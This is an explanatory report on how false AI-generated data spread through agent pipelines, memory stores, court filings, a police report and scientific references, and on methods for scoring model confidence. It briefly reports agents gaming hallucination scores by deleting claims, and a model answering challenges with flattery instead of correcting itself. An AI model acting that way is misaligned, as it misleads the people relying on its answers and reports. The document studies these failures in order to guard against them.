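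The agents lowered their hallucination scores partly by weakening or deleting claims. When the researchers followed claims from one agent to the next, 35.2% were corrected, 19.4% were weakened, 21.3% stayed false and 7.3% got worse. Agents deleted another 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases they damaged or removed a true claim. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Among the six model orders, the two with the lowest hallucination scores also had the lowest accuracy. An agent can improve its hallucination score by saying less, but that is of little use to a program that needs the cost figure.

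### What lets a later agent repair an error

The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* could check a claim about photosynthesis against the question and their training, but the analyst in the Boeing example had neither the filing nor any reason to remember the figure. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested how much this difference matters. Re-derivability is their term for how much of its required information an agent can rebuild from the original problem.

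Their pipeline had four agents in a row, which solved 120 hard arithmetic word problems. Each later agent saw only the message from the one before. The researchers then put a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first message. With Qwen3-14B, this cut accuracy from 57% to 21%. When the three later agents could also read the original problem, accuracy with the planted error rose to 60%, though the same arrangement without the error reached 87%. Showing the problem to just the first agent after the error brought accuracy to about 53%, for some 60 extra tokens per problem on top of about 918. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

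Replacing the words of the problem with blanks removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the problem's content, not from the longer prompt. Passing on all earlier messages did not provide the same benefit, because those messages included the error. This matters for developers who expect a full conversation history to make a pipeline safer.

Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, an agent that reviews the others' work. On Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 61 points higher with an inspector that could read the problem than with one that could not. The inspector that could not read the problem changed no result on either of the two Qwen models. On pipelines with no planted error, it lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama 3.1 8B. The reviewer in the Boeing example is in the same position as the inspector that could not read the problem.

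All four models were small, and the researchers had switched off their step-by-step reasoning. Each problem also contained everything needed to solve it, which is rarely true of a business report. The Boeing pipeline would do better to give the analyst the relevant page of the filing, because asking it to be more careful would not supply the missing figure. The task may also not need a pipeline at all. Without any planted error, Qwen3-14B solved 83% of the study's problems in a single call, compared with 57% through the four agents.

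### Branching pipelines

Several agents working side by side can outvote one that is wrong if they do not share its error. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh of interlinked agents, on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. An error placed in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on average, while an error in the input they all shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

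Even Qwen3.5-122B, the most accurate model when there were no errors, lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was false. The size of the loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a design with feedback rounds. If three analysts all start from the same $71.2 billion figure, their agreement is no evidence that it is right, so the figure should be checked before the pipeline branches.

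Models often fail to find the step where a wrong answer began. For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 agent runs, averaging 7.6 steps, of which 443 ended in a false answer. They asked 13 models to name the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of the runs with false answers. For errors in tool use, the five proprietary models averaged only 11.6%. Longer runs were also harder. GPT-5 found the step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps, but in 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

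These figures probably understate what models can do on ordinary runs, because the researchers removed cases on which four models all agreed, leaving the harder ones, and tested models from 2025 or earlier. Trained annotators agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time before discussion. GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read each run one step at a time, though this took more than three times as many tokens.

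Records of a normal run make it easier to trace an error to its source. When Yu and colleagues deliberately disabled one agent, a method that allowed for changes inherited from earlier agents identified the disabled agent in 77% of cases. A method that measured only how much each agent's own output had changed identified it in 43%. If an analyst's percentage is wrong because of the researcher's figure, the method that ignores inherited changes would wrongly identify the analyst as the source.

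### Errors in memory

Many agents store notes for later use, so a false value can reappear long after the run that produced it. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that answers questions about past conversations and pictures. They replaced a stored fact with a plausible wrong value in 133 cases and, for comparison, reordered the sentences of the same records without changing any facts. By the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. The assistant then answered 45% of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2% after the reordering.

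In 97% of these wrong answers, the assistant quoted the false record as evidence. Such a citation shows where the value came from, but not whether it is true. The wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 points when no other record in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 when one did. When the model reviewed its own work without a hint that anything was wrong, it found no fault in two-thirds of these cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that exposing an error shared by all the records probably requires evidence from outside the memory.

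A stored error can also outlast its visible effects. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted an error in the third turn of simulated conversations and tracked it for twelve more turns. They kept only cases in which the error had entered memory. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error raised the share of false replies by 58 percentage points one turn later, but by only 4 points twelve turns later. The error lasted longer in memory, and a direct question could still elicit it after it had faded from ordinary replies. A tester who reads only the replies might therefore conclude too early that the system has recovered.

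How long the error lasts depends on the type of memory. Xiao and colleagues found that it gradually faded from a summary that the model rewrote after each turn, but stayed in a store that kept every exchange as a separate record. But *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents did better when they could keep their original records than when they had to repeatedly merge them into general lessons. The two results are compatible because rewriting can remove true details along with false ones. Developers can also check and correct original records.

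Deleting a false record may not be enough to remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can draw a faulty rule from its past runs, follow it in later ones, and then learn the same rule again from the records of those runs. Its remedy is to keep the records but derive new rules for each task and discard those rules afterwards. Xiao and colleagues found that restoring the correct memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect in the conversations they studied, while restoring the dialogue alone removed 27.5%. Restoring both removed 98.3%, because the assistant's earlier replies had also carried the error into the user's later questions.

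Being selective about what enters memory also helps. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to repeat what they find in similar stored cases, including mistakes. Rules for which records to add and delete improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler policies. Singh and Pawar recommend a check before anything enters memory, though they did not test one. For the Boeing figure, the check would be to compare it with the filing before storing it, while it is still a single number with a known source.

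## Why receiving systems and people accept false data

A program that receives a record usually checks only its form, because checking its truth would mean going back to the source. It commonly checks that data types are correct, required fields are filled, the format is the agreed one and values fall within a plausible range. Suppose the agent that misread Boeing's filing sends its figure to a finance database that applies all four checks.

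| Field | Value | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Boeing | Required field has an entry | Pass |
| Cost of goods sold | 71200000000 | Data type is a whole number | Pass |
| Currency | USD | Format is a three-letter code | Pass |
| Change from the year before | 8.3% | Range is −25% to +25% | Pass |
| Confidence | 0.95 | Range is 0 to 1 | Pass |

The true cost, $63.1 billion, would also pass, so these checks cannot distinguish it from the false one. A narrower range would help little, because a limit of 5% would stop this record but also correct records from every company whose costs changed by 6%.

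Format checks catch some fabrications. A database that accepts only numbers would reject "[REDACTED]" or garbled text in place of a balance, as in the tests by Sethi and colleagues. But if the model made up a balance of $4,182.30, the database would accept it.

A required field can make matters worse. If the cost field must have an entry, the database rejects a record from an agent that honestly left it blank and accepts one from an agent that invented a number. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, found that the models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses where nobody had asked for any, so every invented citation followed a request. This is partly true by definition, because a model that gives no citations cannot invent one. But a required field is also a request, and the agent cannot honestly decline it unless the developer accepts an entry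 such as "not found".

The record also has no link to the source, such as the page and line of the filing. A link would help only if a person or program used it to check the record against the filing. The record also lacks a retrieval status to show whether the tool returned a usable value. The software that runs the tools should fill in this status, because a model that makes up a value can also mark it as retrieved. Finally, the record doesn't specify whether the 0.95 refers to the digits, the field or the whole record.

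### Court filings

False legal citations can reach a court when nobody checks them against their sources. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) discusses the case in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* and explains which checks catch which kinds of error. A free lookup tool from the Free Law Project, which published the article, catches citations to decisions that don't exist. A brief can pass this lookup and still mislead the court, because the tool doesn't check whether a real decision supports the lawyer's point or whether another court has since overturned it. The first check takes careful reading, and the second takes a service that tracks later rulings. Hicks also cites a test in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had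 set aside.

The researcher Damien Charlotin collects court decisions about such filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the collection held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. The fourth quarter's 117 cases cover less than eight weeks, so it is too early to compare them with earlier quarters. Charlotin does not think the total is large, all things considered.

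Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and filings in which people used AI and got everything right, so none of these numbers is an error rate. The decline might also mean that lawyers check more before they file, or that judges now mention the problem less often.

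It is equally hard to tell whether lawyers or people without a lawyer make errors more often. Most of Charlotin's cases involve people without a lawyer, though Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of a British collection to people without a lawyer and 18% to licensed lawyers. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group errs more. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many filings each had prepared with AI. Some of Lee's entries are also only suspected cases of AI use.

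Legal training is clearly no guarantee, however. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent in a case before the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The precedent apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*

### A police report

An AI search was also the likely source of a false statement in a British police report. The football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham in November 2025, and a local safety advisory group advised Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets. West Midlands Police then sent the group a report, dated 24 October, which said Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match. *Inspection of police forces' contributions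 to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, reports that one interviewee traced the error to a Microsoft Copilot search. The chief constable had told both the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI for the report.

The invented match had two real clubs, a real competition and a valid date, so it would pass any check of form. A list of either club's past matches would have exposed it. But Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. A speaker in the House of Commons, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, called it extraordinary that nobody had cross-checked the information with other sources. The police passed the match on to the advisory group as a plain statement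 of fact.

It is less clear how much harm the invention did. The Independent's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs* reports that it helped police to justify the ban. But it does not appear to have been among the reasons the police first gave the group. The group had settled its advice on 16 October after an oral briefing that, by Cooke's account, did not contain the written report's additional errors. However, the group intended to use the written report for a fresh decision, and Cooke thinks the commanders already had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.

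The report also contained many errors that Cooke does not connect with AI. It gave the number of Dutch officers at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam as 5,000, but the Dutch police told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias about the fans affected the force's assessments. An organization with such a bias is poor at catching false data from any source, because it has little motive to question whatever supports its case.

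The whole affair, not just the invented match, had severe consequences. In January 2026 the home secretary declared no confidence in the chief constable, the first such declaration in two decades according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026). The chief constable later resigned. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

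### References in scientific papers

Scientific references are one of the few places where researchers can estimate how often false data get through, because large indexes list most published papers and a program can look up every reference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers this way in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Some real references fail to match, for instance because an index does not cover the source, so they measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT and attributed the increase to hallucination.

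By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, 1.91% on SSRN, a similar server for the social sciences, and 0.27% in the journal articles of PubMed Central. If the trend continued through December, the four collections in the study gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, whose job does not include checking reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from a preprint server to a journal, and 85.3% of those references remained after peer review and editing. Well-regarded journals offered only limited protection. The top tenth of journals had markedly lower rates of such references and the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones, but there was no steady trend in between.

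Reviewers may miss false references partly because most affected papers contain only a few among many real ones. If a paper has one invented reference among 40, a reviewer who looks up three at random has a 7.5% chance of finding it. A program that looks up all 40 is much more likely to find it and takes little effort to run.

Looking up a cited title works only if the index has no false entries. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for publications that do not exist. A researcher who searches for an invented title may therefore find an entry that seems to confirm it. Their study counts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, so its estimates probably miss the invented titles that have spread furthest. Opening the cited paper avoids this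 problem and shows whether the paper supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported claims that cite real papers more common than citations of invented papers, and harder to detect.

They also expect higher rates in government reports, clinical notes and company records, which have no comparable index. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### How readers judge a model's confidence

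Readers who do not look anything up can judge an answer only by how it is written and what they already know. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works. It showed 301 non-specialists questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them for the probability that the answer was correct. The answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, and the answers to trivia questions came from a version of GPT-4o.

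The participants did not see the models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text as it generates them. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the models' confidence and the participants' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' ratings, based on the models' ordinary explanations, scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

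On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The size of this effect is uncertain because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly. This gave participants more low-confidence answers than people would normally see, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase about certainty. A report-writing agent that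 turns one false number into three fluent paragraphs may therefore make the number more believable without adding any evidence.

People who thought they knew a subject did not do reliably better either. With GPT-3.5, those who rated their own knowledge above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Real specialists might do better, and newer models write differently, so the exact figures may not apply to a current system. The trivia participants were also told not to look up the answers, though looking them up would be the obvious thing to do at work.

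Whether people check AI output at work depends partly on whether anyone cares about the errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the mistakes. Even people who know about hallucinations can fail to catch them. Axios also mentions a reporter covering AI who lost a job over hallucinated quotes, and a book on AI and truth that contained several made-up or misattributed quotes. Asking the people quoted would have exposed the false quotes.

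Asking the model whether its answer is right is a much weaker check. In a Harvard study that Axios describes, when consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong, the model responded with flattery and other persuasion instead of a correction. A reader who asks the model for reassurance will probably get it even if the answer is wrong.

Companies that run agents report a similar gap between intention and practice. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. Of those surveyed, 85% thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, but 58% said they could reliably catch it. The true share may be lower, since people cannot count the invented answers they missed, and more than half of the respondents had no way to measure the quality of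 their agents' output.

Steyvers and colleagues also examined whether it helps to match the wording of an answer to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings from their second experiment where an unsure, somewhat sure or sure explanation happened to fit the model's confidence. In this selection, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not choose more correct answers themselves, because they had no other source of knowledge to turn to when the model was unsure. A receiver with access to the filing or the fixture list could use unsure wording to decide what to look up, as long as the confidence behind the wording is informative.

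## How confidence scores are produced

A system has to produce a confidence score without access to the right answer, so it relies on indirect evidence: the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, the agreement between repeated answers, a percentage the model writes out, a second model's assessment, or the outcomes of similar past runs. The 0.95 stored beside Boeing's $71.2 billion could come from any of these, and each would miss different errors.

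### Token probabilities

Before a model chooses each token, it gives every candidate a probability. Software can save the probabilities of the chosen tokens and combine them into a score at almost no extra cost. Their product is the probability of the whole answer. Programs usually add logarithms instead, because the product of many probabilities becomes extremely small:

log *P*(*s* | *x*) = Σ log *P*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ₋₁, *x*)

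Here *x* is the prompt, *s* is the answer and *s*ᵢ is its *i*-th token. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, its probability is 0.68. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, comes to only 0.36, so this score penalizes long answers. The length-normalized form divides the sum by the number of tokens, *N*:

(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ₋₁, *x*)

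The two answers' scores, converted back to probabilities, are now 0.88 and 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use this averaging in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) but note that it has little theoretical justification. Averaging can also hide a low probability on the token that matters most. If a sentence about Boeing's costs has fourteen tokens at 0.99 and one token in the figure at 0.30, the sentence scores 0.91. A developer who wants a score for the figure should use only the figure's tokens.

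Even then, the score measures how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is true. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability of one answer, so each can score low even if the model never names another city. A false value can also score high because it is easy to predict. When the analyst in the Boeing pipeline copies $71.2 billion from the researcher's message, the digits are already in its prompt, so their token probabilities will probably be close to 1.

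Token probabilities are still useful for some comparisons. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) studied three families of open models on six benchmarks. Across different questions in the same benchmark, more probable answers were usually more accurate, especially in mathematics. The main exception was a test of following instructions, where models that had not been trained as assistants showed the opposite pattern. Among repeated answers to the same question, probability was not consistently related to correctness. Token probabilities might therefore help a reviewer choose which of 1,000 records to check, but not which of ten versions of one record to keep.

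The relationship between an answer's probability and its correctness can reverse within one model. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. A higher probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off, but an error with reasoning on. A developer who changes this setting therefore has to test the score again.

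### Agreement between repeated answers

Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a model that is unsure of a fact often gives different answers when asked several times. The simplest agreement score is the share of answers that match the most common one. This works for multiple-choice questions, but in free text the same answer can come in many wordings. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, groups the answers by meaning first:

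1. The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. Another model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. A program estimates the probability *p* of each group and calculates the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*. Zero means that all the answers have the same meaning, and higher values mean more disagreement.

The standard version estimates *p* from token probabilities. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each group instead, so it needs only the text of the answers. It performed about as well.

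Suppose a model gives ten answers about Boeing's cost of goods sold. Seven say $63.1 billion in various wordings, two say $71.2 billion and one says $65.7 billion. The discrete semantic entropy is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80

| Ten sampled answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven say $63.1 billion, two $71.2 billion, one $65.7 billion | 0.7 | 0.80 |
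| All ten give different figures | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| All ten say $63.1 billion (true) | 1.0 | 0 |
| All ten say $71.2 billion (false) | 1.0 | 0 |

The false figure in the last row gets the best possible score, so it looks more reliable than the true figure in the first row, which appeared in most of the samples.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that vary from sample to sample, which they call confabulations, and state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. On 30 combinations of tasks and models, it had an average AUROC of 0.790 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The models were open models from 2023, such as LLaMA 2, and they answered without access to documents. Many of the models' errors must have varied between samples for the method to work this well.

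In other tests, models repeated many of their errors across samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. Althoubi cites results by Tan and colleagues (2025), in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting inconsistent errors but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors the model repeated in all fifteen samples.

Even a strong model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer, so high agreement is not a safe reason to accept one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs by 53 members of a graduate computing course, who drew 50 answers to each question. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, reached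 that level in 59% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 28% of those. A rule that accepted any answer with at least 80% agreement would therefore have accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the larger model. The 48% is not a general error rate, because an extraction task should produce fewer errors than GPQA and some of the benchmark's official answers may be wrong.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers less frequent but more likely to match each other. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Althoubi found that the chance of two wrong answers to the same question matching rose from 38% to 51% when Qwen3-8B used reasoning, and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The chance rose in all ten comparisons of model and benchmark. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. Users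 therefore see fewer errors with reasoning on, but checking whether samples agree catches a smaller proportion of them.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation. A financial pipeline would need a rule for whether "$71 billion" and "$71.2 billion" count as the same answer. Long reports need extra steps because two versions may agree on one fact and disagree on another. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the answers to those questions.

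In an agent pipeline, the samples may also share a bad input. When the tool returned half of the rows, as in the revenue example, ten samples would probably all give the same false total. Lin and colleagues note more generally that examining a model cannot reveal uncertainty that comes from its tools and surroundings. Repeating the tool call as well would help only if the fault were temporary.

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes more. Stopping once the answers agree reduces the number of samples needed. In a simulation by Ding, it lowered the average from 50 to 20 with the same error rate. Repeating a whole run may not be possible if the agent changes something outside the model. For example, repeating a run in which an airline's agent issues a refund could issue the refund again each time. The developer could resample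 only the agent's closing message, but all the samples would then depend on the same earlier steps.

### Stated confidence

A developer can get a stated confidence by asking the model for it. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) told an agent in its final prompt to write its confidence as a percentage on a new line after the answer. A program then extracted the number. Developers can also include a "confidence" field in the output format they require. Either request adds only a few tokens and works with any model that follows it. But the model generates the number as text, so it may not match the probabilities the model assigned to the answer.

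Extracting a confidence rating from the model's response can also fail. Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini for ten ratings per question and averaged them, but could extract usable ratings for only 39 of 50 GPQA questions and 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems. When extraction fails, a pipeline should store the score as missing, because a default value would add a made-up confidence score to a record that may also be made up.

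A related method, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score, so it needs access to token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that first showed the model its other sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. That version had an average AUROC of 0.698, about the same as entropy calculated without accounting for meaning.

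### Judges and composite scores

A judge is a model that reads an answer and returns a grade, a yes or no, or a percentage. Using a judge takes at least one more model call, and the cost grows with the amount of material the judge reads. The material also determines which errors the judge can find, as Bu and colleagues' test of an inspector agent showed.

Published accuracy figures for judges can come from tests in which the judge saw the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct answers when they used it to grade agents' responses, and it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of cases. The judges in Advani's study did not see the correct answers, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much seeing the answer helps, but buyers should ask what information a judge had when its accuracy was measured.

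A judge may also make the same mistake as the model it reviews. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. There were 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, but Claude Opus 4.7 had too few errors in common with GPT-4.1 to be sure of an effect. The test was small and exploratory, but it shows that models from two companies can agree on a wrong answer. A panel of judges benefits more from evidence the first model did not have, such as the filing, than from additional members.

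Using the same model to write and judge an answer is riskier still. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied a concept across writing and evaluation. The more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to known mistakes. A model's approval of its own answer may therefore reflect a misunderstanding that affects both tasks.

A composite score combines several signals into one number, often a weighted average. Suppose the finance database from the Boeing example gives 40% of the weight to how well the retrieved document matches the query, 30% to whether the record passes its format checks and 30% to the model's stated confidence. The search found the right filing, the record is well formed and the model states 95%:

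0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.95

None of these parts measures whether the figure matches the filing, so $71.2 billion and $63.1 billion could both score 0.95. An average can also hide a low score in one part. If the document match fell to 0.50 because the search had found the wrong year's filing, the record would still score 0.79. Storing the parts separately would let a program reject a record for a bad match alone, and would show a reviewer what to check.

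Developers can learn the weights for combining signals from examples instead of choosing them, but this has not reliably produced a better ranking. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on mathematics problems and found no gain on other benchmarks. In Ding's test on 50 GPQA questions, a combination of agreement, stated confidence and P(True) had a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement alone. Its correlation with correctness was almost the same (0.30 compared with 0.31), so the combination improved the scale of the scores but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

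### Predictors trained on past runs

A company that has records of earlier runs, with a label for whether each one succeeded, can train a predictor on them. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses the token probabilities from every step rather than just the last:

1. Software records the log-probability of each token the agent generates during the run.
2. It reduces these to 48 numbers, called features. They describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the start and end, and how long the run was.
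3. A logistic model multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The score is σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where *x* holds the features, *w* and *b* are learned from past runs, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Zhang and colleagues chose this simple model because labelled runs are expensive, and they had at most 500 for each benchmark. More complex models gave less stable results with so little data.

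On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the method had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.699 for the average token probability in the last step and 0.655 for stated confidence. On GPQA, the figures were 0.706, 0.614 and 0.593. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, the method's AUROC was only 0.644, but its calibration error was 0.031, compared with 0.686 for the last-step score. Most of that reduction probably came from learning how rarely the agent succeeded on this benchmark, since the AUROC barely improved.

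The learned weights don't always carry over to new tasks. A predictor trained on SimpleQA did as well on a related set of factual questions as one trained on that set, but on GPQA its AUROC was 0.629, against 0.706 for one trained on GPQA. Another, trained on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a predictor trained on that exam, but its confidence scores were off by about 50 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. Its calibration error was lower than that of a predictor trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but it ranked the runs less well (AUROC 0.647 against 0.686). A company that wants to pick out bad runs would therefore do better to collect labels from its own tasks, although Zhang and colleagues present the general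 version as a promising universal layer for reliability.

Other predictors use the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that the model computes for every token it processes and uses to derive the probabilities of the next token. A probe is a small predictor trained on these numbers. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested two kinds in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*. Their action probe averages the internal states from the end of each command the agent writes during a run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and applies a logistic model. Their movement probe uses 28 features that describe how the state changes from step to step.

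The probes were tested on agents that wrote shell commands (Bash), database queries (SQL) and Python programs, in up to ten turns per task. Running the code showed whether each agent had succeeded. The table gives the probes' AUROC for predicting success.

| Task | Model | Token probability | Whole-run features | Movement probe | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
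| Bash | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Bash | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| SQL | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| Python | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Python | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
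| Python | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe outperformed token probability in all nine cases and the whole-run features of Holistic Trajectory Calibration in eight. The exception was DeepSeek on Bash, where the results are uncertain because the agent solved only about 45 of 200 tasks. The token-probability score was averaged over everything the agent wrote, so the probability of a single extracted figure may be more informative.

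All three models were small and open, and it is unclear whether the advantage would be as large for a leading model. Mammen and colleagues also trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task. Farquhar and colleagues had found that a simpler probe got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. However, Farquhar and colleagues note that such a probe can detect some consistent errors, which checking for agreement between answers misses, because it learns from whether past answers were right.

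Once trained, the action probe takes less than 0.05 milliseconds per command. More effort goes into collecting labelled runs and adapting the software that runs the model, because that software normally discards the model's internal states to save memory. The score also applies to whether a whole task succeeds. To score a single cost figure, a developer would need past figures that someone had checked against their filings.

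### What users of closed models can obtain

Users can reach a closed model only through its provider's interface. They can always use confidence scores that need only the text of the model's answers, but the interface may not return token probabilities. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models lists token probabilities as unsupported, along with the setting that controls how random the samples are. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message showing the same restriction for the GPT-5 series.

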